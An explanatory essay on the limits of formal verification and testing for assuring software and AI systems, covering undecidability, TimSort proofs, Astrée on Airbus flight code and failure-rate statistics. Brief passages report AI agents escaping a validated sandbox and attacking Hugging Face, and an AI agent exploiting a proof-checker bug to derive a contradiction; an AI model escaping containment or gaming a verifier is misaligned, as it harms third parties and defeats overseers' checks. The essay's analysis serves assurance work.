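# Formal guarantees in AI assurance: unavailable in principle or unaffordable in practice

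## What a formal guarantee is and the two ways it can be missing

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that mathematically proves statements about computer systems. It produces formal guarantees, which are proofs that a mathematical model of a system meets a specification under stated assumptions. The model is a description of the system exact enough to reason about, often the program text itself. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The assumptions are what the proof takes as given, such as which inputs can arrive and how the hardware behaves.

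Engineers have guarantees of this kind for some compilers, operating-system kernels and small controllers, but not for most software. Nobody has one for the overall behaviour of a driverless car or a large language model. A guarantee can be missing because no method could ever supply it, or because a method exists but costs more than anyone will pay. People often confuse the two cases, partly because they call both "impossible".

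### A proof about sorting

A tester can run a sorting routine on a thousand lists of numbers and find every result correct, but the routine could still fail on the next list. A proof covers every list because it does not check them one by one. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes the usual method. The prover looks for an invariant, a property that holds when the program starts, that every step preserves, and that rules out the bad outcome. Each of these conditions concerns one state or one step, so it can be proved from the code without running it. Induction on the number of steps then shows that the bad outcome never occurs.

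The specification for a sorting routine must require that the output is in order and that it contains the same values as the input, each as many times as before. The first condition alone is too weak, since a routine that always returns an empty list satisfies it. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) uses both conditions in Rocq, a proof assistant (a program that mechanically checks every step of a proof). In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) had language models write programs together with proofs of correctness, and found models meeting weak specifications with trivial solutions whose proofs were valid. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand, about 9% of the specifications were too weak.

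Other theorems about sorting code do not concern order. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) contains a proof about a routine that sorts the even and odd positions of an array separately. The theorem is that the call succeeds and that the output is as long as the input. This is useful, but anyone who hears "verified sorting routine" will expect a proof that the output is in the right order.

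TimSort is the standard sorting routine in Java, Python and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that it runs on billions of devices. It splits its input into stretches that are already in order, called runs, and keeps their lengths on a stack while it merges neighbours. Its designers intended each run on the stack to always be longer than the next one, and longer than the next two put together. Under that rule, the lengths grow so fast that even a huge array needs only a short stack, and Java's version allocated at most 40 entries.

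de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to prove that the rule always holds, and found that it does not. Suppose the stack holds runs of length 120, 80, 25 and 20, which obey the rule, and a run of 30 arrives. Since 25 is less than 20 + 30, the routine merges 25 with 20 and the stack becomes 120, 80, 45, 30. The routine checks only the top three lengths, finds them in order and stops. But 120 is now less than 80 + 45. By repeating this trick they built an array of 67,108,864 elements that needed 41 places, and Java crashed.

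They then repaired the routine and verified the repaired version, and their proof has all three parts of a guarantee. The model was the Java code with its generic types removed and one execution path changed. The assumptions were that the array exists and that the requested range lies inside it. The specification was only that the routine finishes without throwing an exception, so the proof does not show that the output is sorted.

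Python adopted the repair. Java's developers kept the old rule and changed the stack sizes instead. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) reports that this correction was wrong, and the paper's longer version includes an input that needs 50 stack places where Java had 49.

### Assurance, and some words for verifiers

Even with a proof about a model, someone must still decide whether the real system is safe enough to use. Assurance is justified confidence that it is. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask for good reasons to believe that a system will never do certain harmful things, or will do them only rarely, with "rarely" given as a number such as once in a million demands. An assurance case, also called a safety case, sets out those reasons in a structured argument, in which evidence supports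 claims about the system and leads up to one top claim about a stated use.

A formal guarantee enters such a case as evidence, and strong evidence, but it needs company. Kang and Kim list four conditions on which any safety proof depends and which the proof itself cannot establish:

- the program that checked the proof accepts only real proofs;
- the axioms are consistent;
- the definitions capture what people mean by safety;
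- the model matches the system that somebody actually deployed.

Even the proof checker deserves some suspicion. The developers of Lean, a widely used proof assistant, fixed three errors in a single 2026 release that could have let false proofs through, and an AI agent had already used one of them to derive a contradiction. (Kang and Kim reserve the word "assurance" for statements that have a proof. The wider engineering sense is the useful one here, since so often there is no proof of the thing people want.)

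A verifier is a procedure that examines a system and decides whether to certify it. It is sound if it never certifies a system that violates the specification, and complete if it certifies every system that meets the specification. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. A sound verifier that is not complete will sometimes raise a false alarm, which is a warning about an error that cannot occur.

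A yes-or-no question about a class of systems is undecidable if no algorithm answers it correctly for every member of the class. The standard example is whether a program will ever stop running. A question is intractable if an algorithm can answer it, but the time or memory required in the worst case grows too fast for large instances to be practical.

### Would an unlimited budget supply it?

There is a simple test for any missing guarantee. Imagine that the people who want it have as much time, money and computing as they care to ask for. If they could then get the guarantee as stated, it is unaffordable in practice. If they still could not, it is unavailable in principle. Guarantees go missing for four reasons, sometimes several at once:

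1. No algorithm covers the class. Someone wants a tool that gives the right verdict on every program, and the question is undecidable. Cleverer AI does not change this. Kang and Kim prove that a checker guided by a trained model, however good the model, faces the same undecidable questions as before.
2. No finite evidence settles the claim. Someone wants certainty about an unlimited range of inputs and has only a record of observed behaviour.
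3. No specification or faithful model exists. Nobody can write down the requirement, or describe the system's surroundings, precisely enough for a proof to be about the right thing.
4. The cost is too high. A method would work, and the bill exceeds the budget.

Of the four obstacles, only high cost can be overcome with more money. The other three are limits in principle, though some are much more certain than others. Undecidability is a theorem, whereas the claim that no specification exists usually rests on nobody having managed to write one, and someone still might. Judgments about cost rely on estimates, which go out of date.

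The limit on finite evidence is easy to overstate. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) illustrates it with a toy system that takes a number between 0 and 1, outputs 1 whenever the number exceeds a threshold $\theta$, and counts as acceptable if $\theta$ is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so tests that miss that range cannot tell the acceptable system from the unacceptable one. More tests narrow the range in which two such systems can differ undetected, but no finite number of tests eliminates it.

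So far this is right. Agarwal then concludes that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast at once, and gives two independent arguments. The first concerns computation and holds however many inputs the verifier tries. For ordinary neural networks the question is, as far as anyone knows, intractable, and for systems that can simulate any program it is undecidable. The second generalises the sliver example and assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. A verifier that can open the system and read the value of $\theta$ settles the question immediately. Similarly, a finite proof can show that a sorting program works on infinitely many lists, because the prover works from the code. The second argument does limit claims that rest on observed behaviour alone. Whether that limit applies in a given case depends on what else there is to examine and whether anyone can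 understand it.

### The verdict belongs to the exact claim

The undecidability theorems show that no method works for every program. They don't show that a particular program has no proof, though people confuse the two claims without noticing. A yes-or-no question about one fixed program is always decidable, because either an algorithm that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. The difficulty is finding out which. Kang and Kim make the same point about safety. No single procedure sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones, but this leaves open whether a particular program has a safety proof.

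For any fixed set of consistent axioms of the usual strength, some safe programs have no safety proof from those axioms, so a search for a proof can run forever without the searcher knowing whether to give up. But engineers choose which programs to write, and they can write one with its proof in mind, as Kang and Kim recommend for any system that contains an AI agent. The TimSort repair is a small example. Adding one comparison, of the fourth length on the stack, made the intended rule true and therefore provable.

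Claims also differ in strength. "This certainly never fails" and "this fails less than once in a million hours" need different evidence, and one can be true while the other is false. Auger and colleagues thought the remaining Java error was very unlikely to turn up, so "TimSort almost never crashes" was presumably true for all the years in which "TimSort never crashes" was false. Failure-free running cannot establish that a system never fails. Enough of it can support a claim about a failure rate, though very low rates require an absurd amount.

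A failure rate also depends on who supplies the inputs. Ordinary users would hardly ever produce the fatal array by chance, but an attacker could construct it on purpose, so the same code has a different failure rate on a public server than in a spreadsheet. A proof that a routine never overruns its stack covers every input, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the machine running the routine, whose memory chips occasionally break down.

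### Costs that no one could ever pay

Intractable questions fit the unlimited-budget test badly. The clearest example comes from a logic called WS1S, whose sentences are about whole numbers and finite sets of them. WS1S is decidable, which means an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is true. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved in 1974 that a circuit able to do this for every sentence of up to 610 symbols needs more than $10^{125}$ logic gates (*Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, published in a journal in 2002). The known universe has no room for that many gates, even ones as small as protons. Under the test, this still counts as unaffordable in practice rather than unavailable in principle, even though no civilisation could build the circuit.

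Yet people routinely decide WS1S sentences. *MONA Implementation Secrets*, by Klarlund, Møller and Schwartzbach, describes a program that does this and has had many applications, and calls it "remarkably efficient in practice". This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the bound applies to a circuit that must handle the worst sentences, and most sentences that engineers write are nothing like those.

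Physical computers raise the same puzzle. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, so in principle one could check its safety by visiting every state it can reach. Kang and Kim concede that undecidability therefore does not strictly apply to it, but they treat the machine as if it were infinite because this check is infeasible with billions of bits. An invariant may still prove the machine safe, because checking an invariant does not require visiting the states individually.

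It seems best to count intractability as a limit of practice, and then to ask whether anyone has proved that the worst case requires a huge amount of computation, and whether the instance at hand resembles the worst case. Calling a problem intractable doesn't settle either question. There is such a proof for WS1S, but for the large family of NP-complete problems, the worst-case difficulty is a conjecture that nearly everyone believes and nobody has proved.

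### Two expensive mistakes

People who call a formal guarantee impossible when it only takes a lot of work have an excuse to stop pursuing it. Moshe Vardi, writing in Communications of the ACM in 2011, recalled that as a new graduate student he saw unsolvability as "an insurmountable wall". By 2011 other researchers had built tools that prove termination for many real programs. De Gouw and colleagues list the standard complaints against verification, among them that it is too expensive and does not work for real software, and respond with their work on TimSort. The proof took over two million inference steps, thousands of them by hand. That is a lot of work, but the amount a proof requires can change. Bursuc and colleagues report that language models' success on one set of verification tasks rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. Such progress would give a team reason to reconsider a proof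 it had rejected as too much work, but not one it had rejected as impossible.

The opposite mistake is to promise a guarantee that nobody can deliver. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment beforehand, as Kang and Kim recount. More testing might have found the hole, but no amount of testing alone could have proved that there was no way out. A supplier who offers such proof in return for a larger testing budget is making this mistake.

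Cheap proofs can be oversold in the same way. Bursuc and colleagues expect AI to cut the cost of "bug-free software" dramatically, which is reasonable where someone has written a good specification. Where nobody can write one, cheaper proofs hardly help, and a customer who buys one anyway may get a program that meets its specification but is useless, like the one that returns an empty list.

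## Flight-control software and the undecidability of program errors

No C program should ever divide by zero, read outside an array, or compute a number too large for the variable that has to hold it. These rules already serve as a useful specification, so nobody has to write a formal one before checking a program against them. Programmers call the violations run-time errors, and a tool can list from the source code every place where one might occur. Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues (2003) therefore targeted them in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*.

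Whether a program is free of run-time errors is undecidable. Yet since 2003 engineers have had a proof that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340 has none. The A340 is a fly-by-wire airliner, so computers sit between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces of the wings and tail. The two facts are compatible, but explaining why requires being precise about what the impossibility theorems cover.

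### The halting problem

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual proof. Suppose a procedure takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program halts on that input. We can then build a new program, $q$, that takes the text of a program $p$ and runs the procedure to find out whether $p$ would halt when given its own text as input. If it would, $q$ enters an endless loop. If it would not, $q$ stops at once.

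If $q$ halts on its own text, the procedure must have answered no, which was wrong. If $q$ runs forever, the procedure must have answered yes, which was also wrong. So no such procedure exists.

Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument that the halting problem is undecidable in a 1952 book, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. The argument is usually credited to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu point out that it isn't there. Turing's machines run forever by design, and the word "halt" does not appear. Turing did prove that no algorithm can tell, for every machine, whether that machine will ever print a given symbol. This problem is equivalent to the halting problem, but it is closer to what an aircraft engineer wants to know, which is whether a program will ever make a run-time error such as dividing by zero.

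### Rice's theorem and its scope

Halting is not a special case. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered programs that generate sets of whole numbers, and took any property that some of these sets have and others lack. No general method can tell from a program whether its set has the property. The modern version concerns the function that a program computes, meaning which output, if any, it returns for each input. The textbook proof derives it from the halting problem:

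1. Choose a property that some computed functions have and others lack. Suppose that a program that never returns anything lacks it. (If such a program has it, use the opposite property instead.)
2. Choose a program $Q$ that has the property.
3. Take any machine $M$ and write a new program, which first simulates $M$ and then, if $M$ ever stops, runs $Q$ on the original input.
4. If $M$ halts, the new program computes exactly what $Q$ computes, so it has the property. If $M$ runs forever, the new program never returns anything, so it lacks the property.
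5. Anyone who could decide the property from the program's text could therefore decide whether $M$ halts, and no algorithm does that for every $M$.

Rice's theorem is about what programs compute, so it doesn't apply to properties of their text, such as whether a program contains a loop, which anyone can check by reading. It also doesn't apply to a property that every program has or that none has. It rules out only a method that works for all programs, and Rice immediately added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions".

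Run-time errors fall slightly outside this scope. Two programs can return the same result on every input even though one overflows a variable along the way, so an overflow is a property of the run, not of the function the program computes. Kang and Kim cover these errors by reusing the construction in step 3 with a $Q$ that causes the error. The new program then causes the error exactly when $M$ halts. This requires that simulating $M$ neither causes the error by itself nor prevents $Q$ from causing it afterwards, and run-time errors meet both conditions.

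### Errors have witnesses

"Some input causes an error" and "no input causes an error" are each other's negation, but proving one is very different from proving the other. To prove that a program can fail, it is enough to give one input and a number of steps, since anyone can run the program on that input for that many steps and see the error. Logicians call the input and the step count a witness, and they call a statement of the form "there is a $w$ that passes a mechanical check" a $\Sigma_1$ statement.

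"No input ever causes an error" is a $\Pi_1$ statement because it has the form "every $w$ fails the check". Even a million harmless runs would not prove it.

No kind of safety certificate that a computer can check exists for every safe program. If one did, a computer could decide whether any program is safe by alternating between two searches, one for an input that makes the program fail and one for a certificate. Every program is either unsafe or safe, so one of the searches would eventually succeed, which contradicts the undecidability of the question. A safety proof is a certificate of this kind, so some safe programs have no safety proof from a given set of axioms.

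### What a better search changes

Kang and Kim prove a proposition about how much it would help if an AI model became extremely good at finding errors. A proposer, which may be a model, suggests candidate answers to a problem one after another, and a mechanical check tests each one. In bug-hunting, the problem is a program and a candidate is an input paired with a number of steps, while in mathematics the problem is a statement and a candidate is a proof. The search returns "yes" at the first candidate that passes and "no" if it uses up its budget without finding one. The budget may be arbitrarily large and may depend on the problem.

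Every "yes" is correct, because the check confirmed it. But if no algorithm can decide which problems have an answer, the search wrongly returns "no" on infinitely many problems that do have one. If there were only finitely many such errors, someone could list them in a table and have the search look up each problem there before answering. The corrected search would be right about every problem, and would therefore decide an undecidable question. Removing the budget doesn't help, because the search then runs forever on every problem that has no answer.

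The proof assumes only that a computer can run the proposer and that the proposer always produces its next suggestion. It therefore covers a model trained on every known exploit as well as a routine that tries inputs in numerical order. The better model finds more errors within a given budget, but it does not make the question decidable.

This is correct but easy to overinterpret. Infinitely many mistakes can still be rare, and the proposition gives no estimate of how often a good search misses an error in the kind of program people write. It also does not rule out finding a safety proof, which is the search that matters most to an assurer. If a model finds one, the program is proved safe for all inputs, however the model came up with the proof.

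### Covering every run at once

The table argument also implies that a sound verifier that always finishes must raise false alarms on infinitely many safe programs. If it rejected only finitely many, a table of those programs would turn it into a decision procedure. According to École Normale Supérieure's *Abstract Interpretation*, tools that are unsound or may never finish are easy to design, and complete ones are impossible. For flight software, the sensible choice is to use a sound tool that always finishes, and to accept some false alarms while aiming for very few.

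Patrick Cousot and Radhia Cousot published a general theory of how to do this, called abstract interpretation, in 1977. An abstract interpreter attaches to each point in the program a description that must cover every state the program could be in when it gets there, whereas testing follows individual runs. The description may also include states that never occur, and this over-approximation makes it simple enough to compute. If no state in the description leads to an error, no real run can have one.

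The simplest descriptions are intervals. Suppose that $x$ lies between 0 and 10, and that the program computes $y = x - x$ and then divides by $y + 5$. In reality $y$ is always 0 and the divisor is always 5. Interval analysis has only the ranges to work with, and subtracting one range from another gives

$$[0,10] - [0,10] = [0 - 10,\; 10 - 0] = [-10, 10].$$

The divisor then lies in $[-5, 15]$, which contains 0, so the analyser warns of a possible division by zero. This is a false alarm. It arises because the intervals do not record that both operands are the same $x$. An analysis that relates variables to each other simplifies $x - x$ to 0 before computing any ranges, which removes the alarm. Cousot, Cousot and colleagues (2005) report in *The ASTRÉE Analyzer* that subtractions of this sort occur in machine-generated code. If the program had divided by $y + 20$ instead, the crude interval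 $[10, 30]$ would have been enough to rule out division by zero.

Each pass through a loop may enlarge an interval a little, so the analysis could go on forever. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser therefore moves it up to the next value in a fixed list of thresholds, the last of which is infinity. This step, called widening, guarantees that the analysis ends, but it makes the result looser. In one example from Cousot and colleagues, a program limits how fast an output can change while it follows an input between −128 and 128. The output also stays between −128 and 128, but the analyser puts it between −261 and 261, which is accurate enough to rule out an overflow.

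### Astrée on Airbus code

Work on Astrée, an analyser based on this theory, began at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris in November 2001. To make it precise, Blanchet and colleagues started with a control program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so they could presume that every alarm was false. They traced each alarm back through the code to where the analysis had lost precision, then improved the descriptions available at that point. A single cause often produced dozens or hundreds of alarms. On their main program, which had 132,000 lines of C and about 10,000 global variables, the number of false alarms fell from 1,200 to 11, or to 3 on some versions.

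Blanchet and colleagues estimate that even a 5% false-alarm rate on a program of a few hundred thousand lines would leave several person-years of manual proof. General-purpose analysers typically raise false alarms on 10% to 20% of basic operations, according to École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*. In November 2003 the Astrée team reached zero false alarms on the A340's primary flight-control software, in an analysis that took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. Cousot and colleagues later reported zero false alarms on programs of 70,000, 226,000 and 400,000 lines, the largest of which took 11 hours 48 minutes. The team also extended Astrée to the A380's software, which Cousot (2007) puts at a million lines, and Airbus used it there before the aircraft's first flight in April 2005.

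Much of the improvement came from facts about control software that a general-purpose tool could not assume. For example, interval analysis finds no upper limit for a counter inside an endless loop, so it warns of an overflow. But these programs count an event at most once per clock tick, and flight time is limited. When the user supplies a maximum number of ticks, the analyser can bound every such counter. Airbus engineers set this maximum to 3.6 million for one program, which is ten hours if the clock ticks every 10 milliseconds.

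Digital filters, which smooth signals such as sensor readings, took some mathematics to analyse. On each pass, a typical filter replaces a pair of values $(X, Y)$ with $(aX - bY + t,\; X)$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants and $t$ is a new input whose absolute value is at most $t_M$. The possible pairs form a region in the plane, which each pass rotates and shrinks slightly. If the region is a box, a corner always ends up outside the old box, so interval analysis keeps enlarging the box and never finds a limit.

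Blanchet and colleagues used an ellipse instead. Let

$$E(X,Y) = X^2 - aXY + bY^2, \qquad 0 < b < 1, \quad a^2 < 4b,$$

so that the pairs with $E \le k$ form a filled ellipse. Substituting the new pair into $E$ shows that, without the input $t$, one pass multiplies $E$ by exactly $b$. The input can add at most $t_M$ to the square root of $E$. A pair that starts inside the ellipse therefore ends with $\sqrt{E} \le \sqrt{bk} + t_M$. This is no more than $\sqrt{k}$ as long as

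$$k \ge \left(\frac{t_M}{1 - \sqrt{b}}\right)^2.$$

For any such $k$, no pair leaves the ellipse, so both values stay bounded for as long as the filter runs. The analyser uses a slightly larger bound to allow for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

Engineers at Airbus then tried Astrée themselves. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe a control program of about 200,000 lines that took around six hours to analyse each time. The first run gave 467 alarms. A group of these came from one frequently used operation, and the engineers could not remove them with the settings they had. The Astrée team added an option that made the analyser widen less often, which reduced the total to 327. Many of the rest came from a function that divides by the difference between neighbouring entries in a table. The entries always differ by more than 1, but the analyser had merged all the positions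 in the table. Instructing it to analyse each position separately left 11 alarms, and further work removed those.

At least one of the 11 was a real problem. The program checked that two hardware registers held large enough values, then divided by their sum. But it read the registers again for the division, and by then the hardware could have changed them to zero.

The engineers had to deal with every alarm, because the analyser's soundness guarantee covers the whole program only when no alarm is left unexplained. After a warning, the analyser continues as if the program stops whenever the error occurs. Delmas and Souyris give the example of a program that may write past the end of an array and later divides by a variable $x$, which is 1. The analyser warns about the array but not about the division, even though the stray write could set $x$ to zero.

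### Restricting the design

Astrée would not have done nearly as well on ordinary C programs, and it does not accept many of them. Cousot and colleagues exclude dynamic memory allocation (where a program requests more memory as it runs), unbounded recursion (where functions call themselves to any depth), backward jumps in the code, and a few other features. These restrictions make the analysis much simpler. A program without dynamic memory has a fixed list of variables, so the analyser can keep a description of each one. Without recursion, it can treat each function call as if the function's body were written there.

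The programs in the family are also unusually regular. A tool generates most of the code from block diagrams drawn by control engineers. Souyris and Delmas explain in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that tasks run on a schedule fixed in advance and that loops inside the generated components are short and local. One outer loop reads the inputs, computes the outputs and waits for the next tick.

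Bounding the loops would not by itself make program errors decidable. Rice showed that his result still holds for the primitive recursive functions, which are roughly the functions that a program can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. For example, a program could read a number $n$, simulate a machine $M$ for $n$ steps, and divide by zero if $M$ has halted by then. This program finishes on every input, but it has an error on some input exactly when $M$ halts, so deciding whether it is safe means solving the halting problem for $M$.

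Fixing the amount of memory as well makes the question decidable, but 10,000 variables of 32 bits each have $2^{320{,}000}$ possible combinations of values, far too many to check one by one. The Airbus proof was possible because the programs are built from a small number of patterns, and specialists could find a simple invariant for each pattern.

No tool can give the right answer about run-time errors for every C program, but Airbus needed an answer only for a few programs written in a style that suits proof. Theorems that apply Rice's result to AI alignment likewise rule out only a method of certification that works for every system. The restrictions on programming style have to come early, because they're hard to impose on an existing program.

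Even within the family, success on the next program is not certain. Delmas and Souyris warn that any change to a program may leave the analyser too imprecise, in which case its developers have to adapt it again. Outside the family, progress has been slower. A successor, AstréeA, analyses avionics software whose tasks run concurrently under an operating system. After four years, its developers could analyse all 1.6 million lines of their main example, though still with many alarms, according to *INS*, from the French national research agency (ANR). As far as anyone knows, the obstacle there is cost, and more refinement might overcome it.

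### What the proof leaves open

This analysis checks only that the program never commits a run-time error, not that its control laws are right. A program that moved the elevators the wrong way whenever the pilot pulled back on the stick could pass without an alarm. Souyris and Delmas write that freedom from run-time errors "is obviously not a proof that this program is safe". They list other properties that need separate analyses, including whether each computation finishes before its deadline, whether the program uses memory safely, and whether accumulated rounding errors stay small.

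The proof also depends on assumptions the engineers give the analyser. They supply the range of every hardware input, and the guarantee no longer applies if a faulty sensor delivers a value outside its range. In the Airbus study, they rewrote some assembly-language functions in C or removed them, and for the sine function they simply declared that the result lies between −1 and 1.

The analyser reads C source code, but the aircraft runs the machine code that a compiler produces from it. Blanchet and colleagues note that this matters on processors that can multiply and add in a single instruction, because that instruction may round the result differently from the two separate operations that the analysis assumes. The compiler must therefore not use it. Astrée is also a large program itself, and a bug in it could make it miss an error, much as a bug in a proof checker could make it accept a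 false proof.

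## Testing for one failure in a billion hours

Astrée showed that the A340's primary flight-control software has no run-time errors, but not that its control laws are right. Testers can gain confidence in the rest by running the software under realistic conditions for a long time and counting the failures. They don't need the source code or a formal specification, as long as they can recognise a failure.

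For software that could bring down an airliner, engineers commonly aim for at most one failure in a billion flight hours, a figure that comes from certification practice. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues, mostly through arithmetic, that no practical amount of testing can establish a rate that low.

### Failures per input and failures per hour

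It makes sense to give a program a failure rate because nobody knows when the next input that triggers a hidden bug will arrive. This is true even though software does not wear out and, as Butler and Finelli accept, a program is strictly speaking either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification.

Suppose each input has the same small probability $p$ of causing a failure, whatever came before it. Then $n$ inputs in a row succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $K$ inputs arrive per hour, the program receives $Kt$ inputs in $t$ hours, so

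$$P(\text{failure by time } t) = 1 - (1-p)^{Kt} \approx 1 - e^{-Kpt}.$$

The approximation is very close when $p$ is small, and $Kp$ is the failure rate per hour.

Butler and Finelli used the example of a system whose probability of failure during a 10-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. That is $10^{-10}$ per hour, ten times stricter than one failure in a billion hours. A flight-control program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in ten hours, so it may fail on at most about one input in $3.6 \times 10^{14}$.

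A program that barely meets this requirement runs for $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. Someone testing a single copy should expect to wait 1,141,550 years for the first failure. Running ten copies in parallel would cut the wait to 114,155 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten. Even 10,000 copies would take 114 years. A single failure is also very weak evidence about a rate, so a proper statistical test would take longer.

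### The zero-failure rule

Testers of a good program will usually see no failures at all. To find out what they may conclude, suppose that the true failure probability is $p$ or higher. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is then at most $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

About $3/p$ failure-free trials are therefore enough to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below $p$. For 99% confidence, the number is about $4.6/p$. The same rule works for hours of operation, and *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates it for the reliability levels in an industrial safety standard.

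Showing by testing that software has a failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 340,000 years for one copy running continuously. Even 10,000 airliners, each running the same software for ten hours a day, would need 82 years.

The 95% means that testers who follow the rule will wrongly accept a program with failure probability $p$ at most one time in 20. A program that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely the program was to be good enough before the test.

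The rule holds only if testers notice every failure, the trials are independent, and future inputs follow exactly the same distribution as past ones. Ladkin and Littlewood imagine a client who wants to use an operating system in a critical product and has logs of $10^8$ hours without a failure. An operating system's behavior depends on what has happened since it started, so the hours are not independent trials. The only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown, and hardly any such run will occur twice. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how the client could show that future runs will follow the same distribution as the logged ones.

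### Trying to get there faster

Butler and Finelli found that testers can check a program in a reasonable time if it rarely receives input. The expected wait for a failure is $R/p$, where $R$ is the time that one test takes and $p$ is the probability of failure on each input. A program that receives only one input a day can meet the hourly requirement with a much larger $p$, and if each test takes a tenth of a second, testers can run a century of inputs in about an hour. The expected test time then falls to 1.32 years, compared with 31.7 years for a program that receives one input an hour.

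This doesn't help with flight control, where the inputs arrive at least ten times a second and nobody can slow them down. Slow programs also tend to need longer for each answer, and someone has to check each answer, which can take longer than running the program.

Another approach is to use a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from how the gaps between failures lengthen as developers remove bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to data from an earlier experiment, in which the failure probability of one program had fallen from 0.98 to 0.00077 per input over six bugs. On the fitted curve, removing each further bug divides the probability by about four, so the program reaches the required level once 23 bugs are gone. But the 23rd bug would show up only once in $10^{14}$ test cases. At ten cases a second, finding it would take 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the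 experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates assume that the trend continues for another eleven orders of magnitude, which nobody can check.

Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, explains why debugging has diminishing returns. Frequent bugs tend to show up first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In data from large IBM products, about a third of the bugs would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit to how bad that bug might be. To be cautious, Littlewood advises treating a repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free time since the last repair.

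A third approach is redundancy. Three teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority output. Suppose each version runs once a second and fails on one execution in a million. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail on the same execution is about $3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-12}$, which makes the system's failure rate about $10^{-8}$ per hour. The testers would only have to establish the one-in-a-million figure for each version, which takes about five weeks under the zero-failure rule.

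All of this depends on the versions failing independently. Without that assumption, the probability that the system fails in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli objected that no feasible experiment could justify the assumption at these levels of reliability. In one of their examples, each version fails once in $10^5$ hours and two versions fail together once in $10^7$ hours. A hundred years of testing would most likely produce no joint failure, so the testers might conclude that the versions are independent and put the system's failure rate at $3 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour. The true rate is over 300 times higher.

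Less reliable programs also provide direct evidence against independence. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, and found far more joint failures than if the versions had failed independently. Littlewood's explanation is that programmers tend to make similar mistakes and that some inputs are hard. If one version fails on an input, that input is probably a hard one, so the next version is more likely to fail on it too. Redundancy improves reliability, but it is difficult to establish by how much in a particular system.

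### Adding evidence from before the test

So far the testers have treated the program as a black box, but real assessors know something about how the developers built it. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked how much a failure-free record should add to that knowledge. They used Bayesian inference, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in.

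Consider first an assessor who knows nothing and finds every failure rate $\lambda$ equally plausible. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the weight on each rate is proportional to $e^{-\lambda t_0}$. The probability that the program survives a further $t$ hours is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda (t_0 + t)}\,d\lambda}{\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t_0}\,d\lambda} = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

For $t = t_0$ this probability is one half, so a program that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of getting through the next year. For a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure on a 10-hour flight, the assessor needs a failure-free run $t_0$ of about $10^{10}$ hours, the same figure that Butler and Finelli reached by a different method.

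Someone with good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a contribution to a mailing list for safety engineers, Strigini recalls the conclusion that the flying done before an airliner's certification added almost nothing to whatever confidence the assessors already had in a $10^{-9}$ rate. He and Littlewood also thought the other evidence was too weak to justify such confidence.

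Bayesian inference requires assessors to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which hardly anyone can honestly do. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the least favourable set of probabilities consistent with them. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo, whose work Ladkin and Littlewood cite, used a single belief, the probability $\theta$ that the program has no bugs.

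The basic bound is easy to derive. After $n$ failure-free tests, a failure probability of $p$ contributes to the chance of failure on the next test in proportion to $p(1-p)^n$. This is never more than $1/(en)$, whatever $p$ is. Since only the share $1-\theta$ of the assessor's belief allows for any bugs,

$$P(\text{next test fails}) \le \frac{1-\theta}{\theta} \cdot \frac{1}{en}.$$

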